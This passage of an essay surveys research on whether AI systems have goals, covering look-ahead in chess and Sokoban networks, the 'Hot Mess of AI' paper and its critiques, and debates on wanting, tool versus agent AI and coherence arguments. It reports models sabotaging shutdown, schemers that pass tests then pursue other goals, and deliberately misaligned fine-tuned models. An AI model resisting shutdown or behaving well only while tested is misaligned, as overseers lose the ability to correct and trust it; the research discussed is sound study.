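This grandmaster-level chess depended on search as well as reflexes. Much of the search happened before the network played, as it had for plants and bacteria. Producing the training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time on a single processor. The finished player also searches one move deep. A short program runs the network on each legal move, typically about 30 of them, and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small versions that name a move directly. These solved 66% of a smaller set of puzzles, compared with 83% for versions that rate every move,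 though much of that gap seems to come from the direct versions having less data to learn from.

The player had a weakness that a planner wouldn't have. In an overwhelming position, the network scores many moves close to 100%, and it has no memory of what it was doing a move ago. It sometimes switched between different ways of winning and ended up drawing or even losing. To avoid this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the top five all scored above 99%, so the network didn't make every decision itself. Against other programs its rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest that programs exploit its occasional blunders more and don't resign lost games as humans do, and that ratings earned against programs and against humans may not be comparable.

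Adding search still helps a lot. In the researchers' own tournament, the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves was rated 2292 by itself, while the full program, running 400 simulations per move, was rated 2858. By the usual formula, the full program would take about 96% of the points in a match between them. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. Those ratings use a different scale from Lichess's. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* also found that search made language models significantly stronger at several board games.

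### Look-ahead inside Leela

A network may look ahead internally even without a search program around it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the part of Leela that proposes moves, which is also a transformer and has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network couldn't.

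In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about the rook's move should affect its choice of the knight's move. The researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the activity for one square into its run on the real board. When they copied the square where White's second move lands, the effect on average would have cut a 50% preference for the right first move to 13%. Among squares unrelated to either move or to the alteration, the most damaging would have cut it to about 37%.

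Jenner and colleagues also found a component that passes information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, did similar damage in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe of Leela predicted White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained network. This is strong evidence of prediction, at least in hard tactical positions. But the researchers didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

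Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that question using 609 puzzles that had an alternative line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, as expected if it was considering both. Cruz also found faint traces of the player's fourth move, but the mechanism varied a lot between types of position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced the computation in a newer version of Leela and found that it processes candidate moves along largely parallel pathways. This is consistent with comparing candidates, but the network's design already favours scoring moves separately.

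A network can contain a planner that doesn't control its output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would have played after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right move but the network output a different one. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers shifted the output towards safer moves, and 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers reduced the effect of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

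The procedure that trained Leela would have put 93% of the weight on the right move if these positions had come up, so the training did not cause these mistakes. A separate output of the network estimates who will win, and in 97% of the puzzles it rated the right move above the one the network chose. If an investigator had found the look-ahead and this estimate, and concluded that Leela plays the move it rates most likely to win, that conclusion would have been wrong thousands of times.

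### Would reflexes have been enough?

The Sokoban work shows that training can produce search in a network that could have learned something else. The competition between directions had already appeared after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of Sokoban network, which makes it less likely that the repeated layers of DRC(3,3) were the only cause.

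These findings don't prove that Sokoban requires search. Proving that would mean showing that no network could play equally well by reflex, which can't be done by examining networks that happen to plan. Sokoban also rewards planning unusually well, because a single push can make the puzzle unsolvable, the rules never change and the whole board is visible. Training would be less likely to favour a network that looks ahead in a task where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo.

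These results also don't show how larger models work. DRC(3,3) has about 1.3 million parameters and the older Leela network about 109 million, far fewer than the leading language models. Both also keep separate activity for each square of the board, so researchers knew where to look for a plan and could check it against the moves that followed. A language model planning a month of work has no such grid. Even in DRC(3,3), the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels or explain why moving the player by one square sometimes makes the network choose a worse route.

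## The behaviour of language models: is there a consistent target?

Researchers can't yet read a language model's plans from its internal activity, as they could square by square with the Sokoban network, so most of the evidence about its goals comes from its behaviour. Its failures should keep leading to the same outcome if it steadily pursues something other than its task, and to varied outcomes if it has no steady target.

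Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which of these happens in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Their research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Splitting an error in two

Their method is to put the same question to a model many times. The distance between the model's average answer and the right one is its bias, and the scatter of its answers around their own average is its variance. If errors are squared distances, then

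error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the fraction of the total error that comes from variance. The proportional heater that holds a room at 16°C instead of 20°C scores 0 in steady weather, because it always misses by the same four degrees. A darts player whose throws scatter around the bullseye but average out exactly on it scores 1.

Almost all the tasks have a right answer, because bias can only be defined relative to a target. Some are multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, and MMLU, a general-knowledge test. In SWE-bench, the models try to fix real software faults, and automatic tests check the result. Another set of questions covers attitudes that matter for safety, such as whether the model would mind being switched off.

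The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all from the first half of 2025. All write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Each model tried each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, with three tries for each set. If irrelevant examples swayed a model's answers, this also lowered its measured consistency.

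### Longer reasoning and larger models

Across all the tasks, the models' errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning or actions. Because hard questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, though accuracy was about the same. Oddly, turning up the setting that makes a model reason for longer slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

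Averaging E answers from o4-mini also reduced the variance to about 1/E of its original size. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't take an action back and try again. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance tends to build up over a long run unless something corrects it. A thermostat only corrects drift, so it is hard to beat on this measure.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call this last trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent with size, even on the hardest questions.

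The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser. They wrote a program that starts on the side of a mathematical valley and repeatedly takes small steps in the steepest downhill direction. Each network read the current position as a string of digits and learned to write the program's next step. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. The researchers then let each one take 2,048 steps by itself from 4,096 starting points.

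Larger networks ended nearer the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long run.

They describe this as essentially training a mesa-optimiser, which is an overstatement. Each network only has to output a correction for its current position, which a stabiliser can do. The networks made no random choices, so variance here means that different starting points led to different end points. The test therefore measures how close each network comes to behavioural wanting. By that standard the larger networks did better, even though their errors were less coherent.

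### Accidents or wrong goals?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about bad goals that people train into a system by mistake, and think their results make that problem relatively more important.

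But error-incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise because the rest of the error has shrunk. Suppose a heating system meant to hold a room at 20°C averages 19.7°C, and the temperature typically strays 0.1°C from that average. The squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.01, so the total error is 0.10 and the error-incoherence is 10%. An engineer then adjusts the system so that it averages 19.9°C, with the same scatter. The squared bias falls to 0.01 and the total error to 0.02, but the error-incoherence rises to 50%. The system is now more reliable and just as steady, but its errors are much less coherent.

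*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) made this objection with a more extreme example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of this model's error is "incoherent", and RobertM asked why that should reassure anyone about its goals. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the "Hot Mess" paper's senior author, replied that this would be a much better position, because any wrong goal the model pursued would differ between copies and change over time. He added that AI companies work to reduce their models' total error, not to change the shares of bias and variance in it, so it is worth asking what kind of errors remain.

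The measure only partly answers that question. Another of the paper's authors conceded in the comments on RobertM's post that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they studied, which was whether a model's errors agree between separate tries, not whether the errors within a single run go together. The difference matters in Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, the capable models usually make money, but every model occasionally gets stuck in a "meltdown" loop and seldom gets out.

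This looks like scatter when runs are compared, but within a bad run the model keeps doing the same useless thing, like the ants in their circle. Likewise, if a model followed a harmful plan throughout one run out of 30 and did its job in the others, nearly all of its error would count as variance.

RobertM also complained that the paper rules out schemers by assumption. Schemers are AI systems that behave well during tests so that they can pursue some other goal later. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome people don't want, which would show up as bias. But the bias would show up only once the schemer acted, because during the tests it would give the right answers and there would be no error to measure.

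David Johnston, a commenter, gave a better defence of the paper. People often worry that an AI will become extremely good at getting things done before it acquires the right goals. Such a system would usually know which action best served its wrong goal, so it should fail the same way each time. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against this worry, but Johnston thought they were "extremely weak evidence" about AI systems much more capable than today's.

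Even a real loss of coherence wouldn't make a system harmless. In a small survey that Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023, one group ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. One of RobertM's commenters accepted that a nematode worm is more coherent than a human in this sense, but added that a young civilisation of orcas would much rather have the nematode as a neighbour.

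### Measuring the same answers differently

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the raw data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found a problem with the finding about model size. When each answer is a single letter, the formula counts almost all of a question's error as variance whenever the model's most common answer is right. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores 1, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125.

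Suppose a small model answers two questions nine times each. It gets one right six times and always gives the same wrong answer to the other. It makes 12 errors, but only the three on the question it usually gets right count as variance, so it scores 25%. A larger model gets each question right eight times. Both of its errors count as variance, so it scores 100%, even though it departed from its usual answer only twice, compared with three times for the small model.

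Graham and colleagues used four more conventional measures, such as how often two attempts at the same question give different answers. On all four, the largest model in each of the three families was more consistent than the smallest, even on the hardest fifth of MMLU. This removes most of the support for the idea that larger language models become less consistent on hard questions.

The coding results need careful interpretation for a similar reason. If a model's code passes a test in a fraction p of its attempts, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so the error-incoherence for a single test is just its pass rate. The figure is more useful over many tests because, for a given average pass rate, it is higher when the failures are spread across all the tests than when they are concentrated in a few.

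The finding about length holds up better. Error-incoherence rose with longer reasoning, even though models are less accurate on the questions they reason about for longest, and lower accuracy would tend to reduce it. Still, the cause may lie in the questions rather than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can. If so, longer reasoning would go with more scattered answers whatever model was answering.

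### Do newer models contradict themselves?

Graham and colleagues also gave a different test to 16 standard models, including the newer Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. They wrote 175 short questions meant to leave little room for misunderstanding or indifference, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another model then grouped the replies, putting two replies in different groups if no one could sincerely believe both.

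The standard models took the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question on average. Depending on the model, all 20 replies took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues don't claim this proves that the models are coherent. They chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, and AI companies train their models to answer many questions of this kind consistently.

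The results were very different for models that researchers had trained to misbehave. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code took the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another version, trained on facts that fit Adolf Hitler's life, often answered "Hitler" when asked "Who are you?", but was just as likely to give that answer when the user asked "Who am I?" These models behave badly quite often, without a steady target that would explain it. Some had also become worse at simple mathematics, so part of their inconsistency may be due to lost ability.

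### An agent on a grid

A model can fail to reach a target because it isn't aiming at it, or because it is aiming at it with a mistaken picture of its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these cases by examining both a model's behaviour and its internal representations. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with published parameters, received a text map of a square grid with walls and a goal. At each step, the model reasoned in words and then moved one square. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from completely open layouts to dense mazes.

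The researchers compared each of the model's moves with the best possible one. Every move was optimal on open grids, but only 66.6% were in the densest mazes. Open grids are a weak test, because any move that shrinks the distance to the goal is optimal there, and one of Braitenberg's vehicles could do about as well. In a maze, the right route often leads away from the goal first. The model's results didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start with the goal.

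In another version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It succeeded every time. A simple controller could do this too if someone gave it the rule "go to the key, then to the goal", but the model had to work out that order from a description of keys and doors in its prompt.

When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. 75% of the model's non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't always override this association.

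They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the best probe identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly. It typically placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches may be due to chance, though, because two of the four directions often bring the model closer to the goal.

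Arghal and colleagues also used probes to look for plans. Given the model's activity just before reasoning, the best probe got all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Given the activity after reasoning, it was much better at predicting the next move (66.5% instead of 41.5%) but worse at predicting five or more moves. The model's activity therefore carries some information about where it will go, but far less than the Sokoban network's does. The evidence that the model uses this information is also weaker. When the researchers replaced its activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place, its moves changed only if they replaced every layer at once.

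### How hard does a model try?

The grid tests compare a model with a perfect player, which makes a weak model look aimless. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared each model with what it could have done itself. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

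Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, the model's abilities should get it to 18 cm, and the model averages 17 cm. It scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 67%.

The researchers tested the parts of the job separately to find out what each model could do. In the tower task, the model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is off by about 10%, so it needs several. The models took a fair number of readings when asked for the height of a single block, but every model took significantly fewer when measuring was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure them again, but built a poor tower without doing so.

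Most of the models scored below 100%, and their ranking stayed roughly the same from task to task. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The scores are out of date, because Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in spring 2025 and had to leave out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions.

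A model with a low score may still have aims. Everitt and colleagues point out that companies may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. Their method tests only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so it can't distinguish a model that pursues that goal weakly from one that is also pursuing something else.

### Is the goal in the model or in the observer?

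*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that no test of this kind can measure goals objectively, because behaviour fits too many descriptions. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and each description predicts different behaviour if the cheese moves or changes. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese may wander just like a mouse that doesn't.

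Probes have a different problem, since many internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. In the paper's experiment, up to 1,000 small networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and a classifier was then trained to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The paper concludes that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

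The classifier experiment is weak evidence against Arghal and colleagues' findings, because they looked at the activity of one model while it worked and checked the result against its moves. It is a more serious problem that many descriptions can fit the same behaviour, but an experimenter can narrow them down. Julius Adler did this when he offered bacteria a chemical that fitted their receptors but wasn't food. The researchers did the same when they removed the door, which made the key useless. "Reach the goal" and "reach the goal, and collect keys on the way" had predicted the same moves until then, but now predicted different ones.

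The observer still chooses which descriptions to test, and no experiment can rule out all the others. But whether the model goes for the key doesn't depend on the observer. The paper itself acknowledges that such measures can be useful, provided people are open about their assumptions.

### Targets in the prompt and targets from training

These tests work best when the prompt states the target, because the experimenter then knows what it is and can change it to see whether the behaviour follows. In the grid and block experiments, language models pursue such targets fairly well, though they don't use their full capabilities.

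Testing for a target that a model acquired in training is much harder. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method is of limited use for studying hidden or open-ended goals, because it needs a known target to measure from. When they asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, its answer switched between two options on almost every try. They chose this example because it was one of the most extreme, but it is hard to reconcile with a stable goal of staying switched on.

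Graham and colleagues describe several other attempts to find such targets, with mixed results. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices were closer to a consistent set of preferences. In one test, the models had to choose which country's citizens to save. When Ariba Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to this test, GPT-4o took it every time, so its earlier choices may not have reflected any preference. Other researchers found that models often fail to prefer an improved version of an option they had already chosen, and that their stated preferences don't predict what they do on real tasks.

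Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told models to work through a series of problems and also to let themselves be shut down, and the models often sabotaged the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that this resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems. It is therefore more likely that the models were pursuing the task in the prompt and had misjudged which instruction took priority than that they had a target of self-preservation.

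## Reasoning from hard tasks: does long, difficult work require wanting?

Experiments on existing models can't settle what a superintelligence would need, so some people reason from the tasks it would have to do. Nate Soares did this in 2023, in reply to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want very much. At the time, AI was also bad at long tasks such as large engineering projects. Soares claimed that these two facts were more or less the same, so anyone who expected AI to get good at long tasks should also expect it to start wanting things.

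His argument, with additions he and Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2025, goes roughly like this. A superintelligence would have to carry out long, difficult projects in the real world. Those projects would run into unforeseen obstacles, so no stock of ready-made responses would be enough. The system would have to work out what had gone wrong and find another way to the same target. Anything that does this reliably wants the target in the behavioural sense. But the target needn't be the one its makers intended, and if they tried to switch the system off, that would be another obstacle for it to get around.

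Soares offers less argument for the claim about unintended targets, but he points to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but those people wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them. When their descendants invented birth control, it became obvious that people had never been aiming to have as many children as possible.

He calls the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological. In one respect it is, because behavioural wanting is about overcoming obstacles, and a long project in a messy world has plenty of them. People can still disagree about whether feedback alone could overcome those obstacles and whether the wants that come with success would be dangerous.

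### From the thermostat to the street map

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a thermostat has a little of the property they describe. A rock rolling downhill has none, but they would attribute some to an object that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines. Their disagreement with someone who thinks feedback is enough is therefore about what a system must add to it. *If Anyone Builds It* adds prediction, a search through possible actions and learning from the results.

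Their thermostat with the stuck thermometer, which keeps heating without learning anything, shows what these abilities would do. Suppose the reading is 67°F and an hour of heating normally warms the house by four degrees. A device that could predict the effect of heating would predict a reading of 71°F after an hour, so an unchanged reading would be evidence of a fault. The device would still have to identify the fault, because running the heater for longer may be right if a window is open, but is pointless if the heater is broken and could be dangerous if the thermometer is stuck. It could switch the heater off on a cold day and see whether the reading fell, but only if it could predict what it would observe under each fault.

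An engineer could fix this particular fault much more simply, with a timer that cuts off the heater whenever the reading hasn't moved for three hours. The thermostat would still be a stabiliser. But the engineer has to think of stuck thermometers in advance, and the timer doesn't help with an oven on the other side of the wall. The case against feedback is strong only when there are too many obstacles for designers or training to anticipate and a wrong move is hard to undo.

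Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point by comparing two drivers. One memorises turns, such as a sharp left at the gas station, and the other learns the street map. A town with 100 places has 9,900 routes between them, counting each direction separately, but a map might need only 200 streets. If a street closes, the driver with the map crosses it out and plans again, while the driver who memorised turns has to relearn every route that used it.

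Yudkowsky and Soares think animals crossed this gap gradually, because even a little planning is useful. A spider probably builds its web by following something close to a list of turns. A beaver may be able to try different ways to stop a leak in its dam, such as looking for another sort of twig if the first ones are rotten, though Yudkowsky and Soares admit this is speculation. They argue that if flexible thinking were useless below the human level, mice would still have brains the size of a spider's, because brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Mice must have gained something from their extra neurons, but it might have been sharper senses or more reflexes.

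Still, difficult work does seem to require a model of the world, which agrees with the theorems about agents and world models. A superintelligence would almost certainly need to predict and plan. Whether it would also need a goal of its own is less clear. It might plan towards goals that someone else supplies, as a taxi driver plans a route to the passenger's destination.

### A planner that only answers questions

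Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected to Soares's argument. He argued that a system that is very good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" doesn't necessarily want X. Someone could ask it about Y a minute later, and it would apply the same skill to Y.

Christiano agreed that language models already adapt their suggestions when obstacles appear. If that counts as wanting, he said, people can control what a model wants by changing its prompt. Arguments that AI will turn on people depend on a stronger kind of wanting, which people can't control or reliably detect by testing. He thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two meanings.

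He expected future systems that earn high reward in many different settings to end up wanting reward, or something that reliably goes with it. But he attributed this to training on reward and to general competence, and saw no compelling reason to tie it to long tasks in particular.

Soares had already replied to one version of the question-answering planner, arguing that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write down a complete plan in advance. Suppose a biology project consists of 30 experiments with four possible results each. A complete plan would have to cover all 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) combinations of results, some of which might force the planner to rethink its whole theory. A researcher who works through the project has to interpret only the 30 results she actually gets.

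If asked for a complete plan, the planner might run out of memory or fail to find one. It might return a plan whose main step is to run an intelligent system that makes decisions as results come in, and people would then have to make that system safe. Or it might request the result of each action and recommend only the next one, for reasons its users couldn't follow. Soares thought that calling the planner an oracle in that case would only make people feel better.

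But asking again after every result may be a safeguard. One commenter described how people might train an AI this way for a six-month project, with a person rating how much each hour of its work seemed to help. The AI would learn to do things that look good to the rater over an hour, and it would have much less reason to care how the six months turned out. This might make it less capable, because the rater can't always recognise the best next step. Nobody in the discussion knew how much capability would be lost. Training on the results of six-month projects instead would be very slow, since each attempt takes six months.

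The commenter thought companies often work like this, pursuing long-term plans through people who don't care about those plans. Another participant answered that employees want to please their bosses, who want to please theirs, so people at every level want something. Both can be right, because employees can want things without any of them having to want the outcome the company is working towards.

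The planner in these examples isn't a stabiliser, because it predicts and compares. It lacks only a target that lasts beyond the question. If Christiano is right, a system can have the abilities a thermostat lacks without having a lasting goal, so a system that needs more than feedback doesn't necessarily need goals of its own.

Rohin Shah cited Google Maps as an existing planner that doesn't try to acquire resources or protect itself. One critic replied that Google Maps works entirely within the map people gave it, while a generally intelligent planner would build its own model of the world, including the fact that money and power are useful for almost any plan. The critic also thought it made little difference who carried out the plan, because people who blindly follow a plan they can't understand are just an extension of the AI, and people who do understand it could let the AI carry it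 out for them.

The point about blind obedience is persuasive, but approving a plan is different from handing over its execution. Once the work starts, something unexpected will happen, and the AI will have to change the plan to one that nobody has approved.

Other people defended Soares by saying that controllable wants are still wants. One of them wrote that an AI would be very safe if it wanted whatever its prompt specified and people could read its wants, but that it would still count as wanting things. The title of Soares's post is about wanting in general, not specifically hidden or uncontrollable wanting. Christiano replied that in that case he would rather show people examples of language models achieving goals and warn them that these systems would become more common and more competent. The defender answered that he already gave almost exactly that pitch.

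By then they agreed about most of the facts, and their remaining disagreement was partly about where to draw the boundary of the system. A program can repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and carry out each answer. The model may have no lasting target, but the model and program together will keep pursuing one. So someone could build a dangerous system without training a network that has goals of its own, although in this case people would at least know where the goal was written down.

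Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, agreed with Soares's post that the two abilities go together, but thought this didn't show that people were doomed. An AI could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and integrity could win whenever the two conflicted. Developers might be able to design its wants so that betraying people never appealed to it. Or they could choose not to build systems that pursue long projects by themselves.

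### Does training explain the wants away?

In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow objects to the whole vocabulary of wanting. He starts from the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It follows simple instructions, reads its input and memory, and produces an output, all without having desires.

Simple instructions can produce behaviour that nobody understands. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for determining from a program's code what its output will be like. Fortnow thinks people mistake this complexity for agency. If an AI seems to pursue a goal, he writes, this is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". He worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much.

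Some of Fortnow's readers asked whether human brains do anything other than compute. If they don't, then computation can produce things that at least strongly appear to have goals. Fortnow's argument also doesn't rule out behavioural wanting, which doesn't depend on the mechanism behind the behaviour. A homing torpedo gets its behaviour entirely from its builders, but the crew of the ship it is chasing still has to evade it.

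Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that an AI's goal-like behaviour comes from training, and this is one reason they are concerned. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of their supplement, they argue that AIs tend to become more driven as engineers train them to be more effective, and that engineers can't make them docile just by wishing for it. Fortnow has a stronger point if he means that we shouldn't infer humanlike independence, with ambitions and grudges, from success at a task, but the long-task argument doesn't rely on that inference.

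### Tools that become agents

The planner that only answers questions is a tool AI, which predicts, classifies or advises while a person approves and carries out every action. An agent AI acts on its own. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that restricting AI to tools won't get us superintelligent results safely.

One of Gwern's reasons is economic. If a job takes 3,000 steps and the AI needs a second to choose each one, an agent could finish choosing in 50 minutes. If a person had to spend a minute approving every step, the approvals alone would take 50 hours. Gwern also expects agents to learn better than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to investigate and which data to learn from. A company that insisted on tools would then have slower and less intelligent systems than its competitors.

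RAND, an American research institute, has estimated the size of this incentive. It modelled a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where AI can replace human workers completely. By 2045 the economy of Agent World was three times larger. The model assumes that people in Agent World have made advanced AI safe, so the figure measures the incentive to build agents but gives little evidence about what would happen if people built them.

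A planner might even recommend being made into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool AI for the best plan she could carry out with the resources she controls. One of those resources is the AI, which may be much better at the job than anyone else she could employ, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. Despite the paper's title, the AI only has to answer correctly to recommend this, and doesn't have to want it. She can rule out such plans, but she would then have to accept a worse one.

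One reply to Gwern is that tools and agents will specialise. Very large models that learn to predict fixed collections of data would supply most of the intelligence, and a comparatively small amount of further training would turn them into agents when somebody needed one. This is a plausible account of how to build an agent, but it is less reassuring about safety, because it means that a powerful tool needs little further training to become a powerful agent.

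Gwern's argument and RAND's model are about what people will choose to build. They don't show that intelligence requires goals. If anything, they suggest the opposite, since nobody would have to turn a tool into an agent if every sufficiently intelligent tool already was one.

### Coherence arguments

Some people have tried to show more directly that any very intelligent system would pursue goals, using mathematical results about consistent choice. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. It starts with an apple and pays to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again, but three pennies fewer.

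Coherence arguments generalise from cases like this. To avoid choices that are bad by its own standards, an agent must act as if it gave every possible outcome a number, called a utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A superintelligence presumably wouldn't keep making mistakes that humans could spot, so it would maximise expected utility. Many people believe such maximisers are dangerous.

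Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot might do nothing but twitch, with wiring that makes it twitch left, then right, then right again. A utility function could award one point each time the robot does what its wiring makes it do at that moment, and nothing otherwise. The robot would score three out of three, so it perfectly maximises expected utility, yet it is harmless. The same construction works for a thermostat, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends it to every object in the universe.

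One reader worried that the robot might seek resources to make sure it could keep twitching. Shah replied that the robot isn't trying to make future twitches more likely. If it breaks down and lies still, its behaviour fits a utility function that assigns the highest utility to breaking down and lying still.

He also explained why the mathematics was never likely to show that AI is dangerous. A utility function is a compact way of describing choices. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs, and someone could record which outcome an agent chooses from each pair. If the choices are consistent, a ranking of the 100 outcomes gives the same information. Utilities extend this to gambles, such as an even chance of one outcome or another. But the danger depends on which outcomes the agent ranks highest, and consistency doesn't determine that.

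Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defends a weaker conclusion. She accepts that coherence doesn't logically rule out any behaviour, but argues that it might make some kinds more likely, because an agent can look consistent from outside while its actual preferences conflict.

In Grace's example, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 weekly discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something worse than the original $5 membership. If the program actually prefers its user to have more money, then it and anyone who owns it have a reason to change how it makes decisions, even though an onlooker could invent a utility function that this sequence maximises. Grace expects that such changes would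 usually leave the program's aims much as they were and make it pursue them with less waste, which would make it more goal-directed.

She admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also notes that the arguments don't obviously apply to something that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

Shah replies that the argument works if an agent already cares about fairly simple things, but that the argument then assumes goals from the start. That seems correct. Grace gives a good reason to think that a system with muddled goals will become more single-minded, but no reason to think that a stabiliser will acquire goals, since a stabiliser such as a thermostat can't lose money through a series of bad trades.

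In 2026 Yudkowsky suggested a different source for the goals. Reinforcement learning usually grades the results of an AI's actions, and strategies that go round in circles get poor grades, so training removes them. Another researcher thought this was a good argument, but said it rests on how companies train AI and not on a coherence theorem. He compared the theorem to a pretend stock market run by teenagers who don't care how much fake money they end up with and only want the prices to show funny numbers. A serious trader could take their money all day without making them worse off by their own standards. Someone replied that the teenagers would soon run out of money, and the serious traders would then set the prices. So competition can favour agents that care about outcomes, even if logic doesn't require every agent to care about them.

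### Did wanting arrive with longer tasks?

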